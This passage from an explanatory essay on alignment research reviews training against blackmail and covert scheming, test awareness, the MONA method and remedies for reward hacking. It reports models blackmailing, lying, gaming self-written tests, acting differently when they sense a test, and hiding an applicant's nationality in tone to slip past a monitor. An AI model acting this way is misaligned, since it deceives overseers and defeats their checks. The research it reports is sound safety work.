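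All the examples in the second row showed the right action in situations much like the tests, but training on them had little effect. Most of the improvement came from adding explanations. In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Yet training on these worked as well as training on the largest set of temptations, with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment.

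Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement in alignment lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 had learned how to behave in chat but, as an agent, fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

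The main objection is that a model may learn to recite principles without being guided by them, a risk Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge. Jose and Stastny cite two studies with less encouraging results than theirs. In a 2026 OpenAI study, the benefits of training on documents about aligned AI often disappeared after further training or in more realistic tests. Khursheed and colleagues found that adding documents to constitutional example answers brought no improvement and left more misalignment that appeared only when a trigger was present.

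It is also unclear what the successful training changed. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may teach a reward-seeker only what graders reward in certain settings. The advice examples could teach such a model that Anthropic's graders disapprove of blackmail, leading it to avoid blackmail in every test. The wide transfer is good evidence that the model did not just learn to refuse in familiar scenarios, but it does not rule out this broader strategy. Testing for it would require a scenario in which the model believes that graders want something the constitution forbids.

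### Training against scheming

OpenAI and Apollo Research met this problem directly in 2025, when they tried to train o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions, such as lying, sabotage or hiding important information. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo described the work in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* The researchers wrote up to a page of principles, beginning with a rule against covert action and deception. They then used OpenAI's method of deliberative alignment:

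1. The model attempts tasks with the principles in its prompt.
2. The researchers keep attempts in which it acts openly and cites the principles in its reasoning.
3. They remove the principles from the prompt and train the model to imitate those attempts.
4. They use reinforcement learning on similar tasks, rewarding only the actions and ignoring the reasoning.

They ignored the reasoning at the last step because rewarding it could teach the model to write what a grader wants to read. In the main training tasks, the model could finish only by secretly breaking a rule, so it had to refuse and report the conflict. Other tasks had conflicts it could resolve honestly, which stopped it from learning to refuse everything.

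The researchers tested the models in 26 different environments with a much wider range of covert actions. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. These figures count only cases in which the model's reasoning made its intent unmistakable; a looser count would roughly double them. The trained models usually cited the principles as their reason for acting openly. In the remaining failures, a model sometimes ignored the principles, or cited them and lied anyway. Occasionally it invented a principle requiring it to lie.

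But the training also made the models more likely to write that somebody was testing their alignment. This happened in about 5% of cases afterwards, roughly double the earlier rate for o3. Both "do not deceive" and "do not deceive when this looks like a test of deception" would have done well in training and testing. Hobbhahn thinks that greater awareness of testing explains part of the improvement but very probably not all of it. We can't tell how much from the written reasoning, since models may recognise a test without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues report that this training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of graders during training, as one would expect if it had partly learned when to be careful.

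Newer models make such tests harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was in a test 54% of the time on the same strict measure, and 80% on a slightly looser one. A low rate of deception in such a model is weak evidence of how it would behave when it thought nobody was checking. The researchers also studied only the easier case, in which the model has no prior instruction or training to resist the change. A model that already had a hidden goal would have reason to learn the second rule.

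### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Another approach limits what kind of plan reinforcement learning can teach. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high reward later, even when nobody understands why it worked. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to reward each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". In the earlier notation, γ is zero, so later rewards drop out of the return, and the objective at each step becomes

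reward now + overseer's estimate of future usefulness

The model may still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance. This method combines the approval and myopia that Hubinger discussed. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the model has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. However, it can still gain by misleading the overseer who judges the present step, as Hubinger's myopic approval-seeker can.

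In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for writing correct tests, even if they covered the problem poorly, and another for code that passed them. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both earn 1.0, and that the model's code earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the model to write trivial tests because they lead to a total reward of 2.0 instead of 1.6. MONA counts only the first reward when training the model to write tests, so it gives the model no reason to prefer trivial ones. The experiment showed this pattern, with the ordinary model earning higher measured rewards but the MONA model writing better code according to independent tests.

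In a second experiment, the model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and made almost perfect decisions without alerting the monitor. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

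The monitor did not cause this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid this information in the tone, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality.

The protection depends on the overseer judging plans before seeing their results. In a variation, the researchers calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the outcome. The model being trained learned to signal nationality to that copy, and the cheating returned. Many obvious ways of automating approval would have this flaw, because they reward whatever leads to a good outcome.

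MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, since one flattering answer can earn high approval. They also expect MONA to reduce performance. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that experts at first took for a mistake, and an overseer would have been unlikely to approve it in advance. They therefore don't recommend MONA for current systems, and see it as preparation for models whose plans people cannot evaluate.

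The method removes a reason for training to strengthen long, hidden plans, so it does more than change the model's beliefs about what graders reward. But it could still produce either a model that wants to help or one that wants approval for its current action. It also does not remove long-term aims acquired elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers give a model a particular character, it may pursue plans that reinforcement learning never encouraged.

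### Better graders and sounder tasks

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the wrong behaviour. When Jose and Stastny fixed their programming tasks so that the tricks no longer worked, the models did not learn to cheat and showed none of the wider misalignment that had previously followed cheating. In this case, fixing the tasks improved the models' behaviour as much as inoculation did, without leaving a habit of cheating.

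Penalising detected cheating may also preserve more of a model's skill than inoculation does. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared several remedies on a Qwen model that had learned to cheat from the example answers it was trained on. Inoculation and penalties both kept cheating below 20% during reinforcement learning, but performance on the real task recovered and kept improving only with penalties. Removing the cheating examples before training also worked, keeping cheating close to zero throughout. All these remedies required some way to tell real success from cheating.

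Developers often lack that information on hard tasks, and a penalty for detected cheating can then teach the model to avoid detection. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious software. After a scanner catches the software, the developers add a penalty for being caught. The agent might avoid the penalty by stopping, or by learning to compress the software so that the scanner misses it.

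Even a perfect grader would not reveal a model's motive. In the coding example, repairing the five faulty tests would let the agent with the intended motive pass all 100 tasks, but the reward-seeker would pass them too. Højmark and colleagues argue that adding more varied tasks would not separate the two motives either. Moving the coin in CoinRun exposed "go right" as the wrong goal, but no such change can expose a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader, because it will do whatever the grader rewards.

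Good graders still help. They remove the advantage that reward-seeking gets from grading mistakes, and they make a reward-seeking model behave well wherever it believes a good grader is evaluating it. That may be enough for much ordinary work, but it becomes less reliable as models take on tasks that people cannot check.

Christiano's recent assessment is similar. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) summarised Christiano's views to introduce a November interview. Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few model generations. But he thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving their successors, which would mean relying on models whose motives developers cannot yet verify. There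 may be little time, since Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow.
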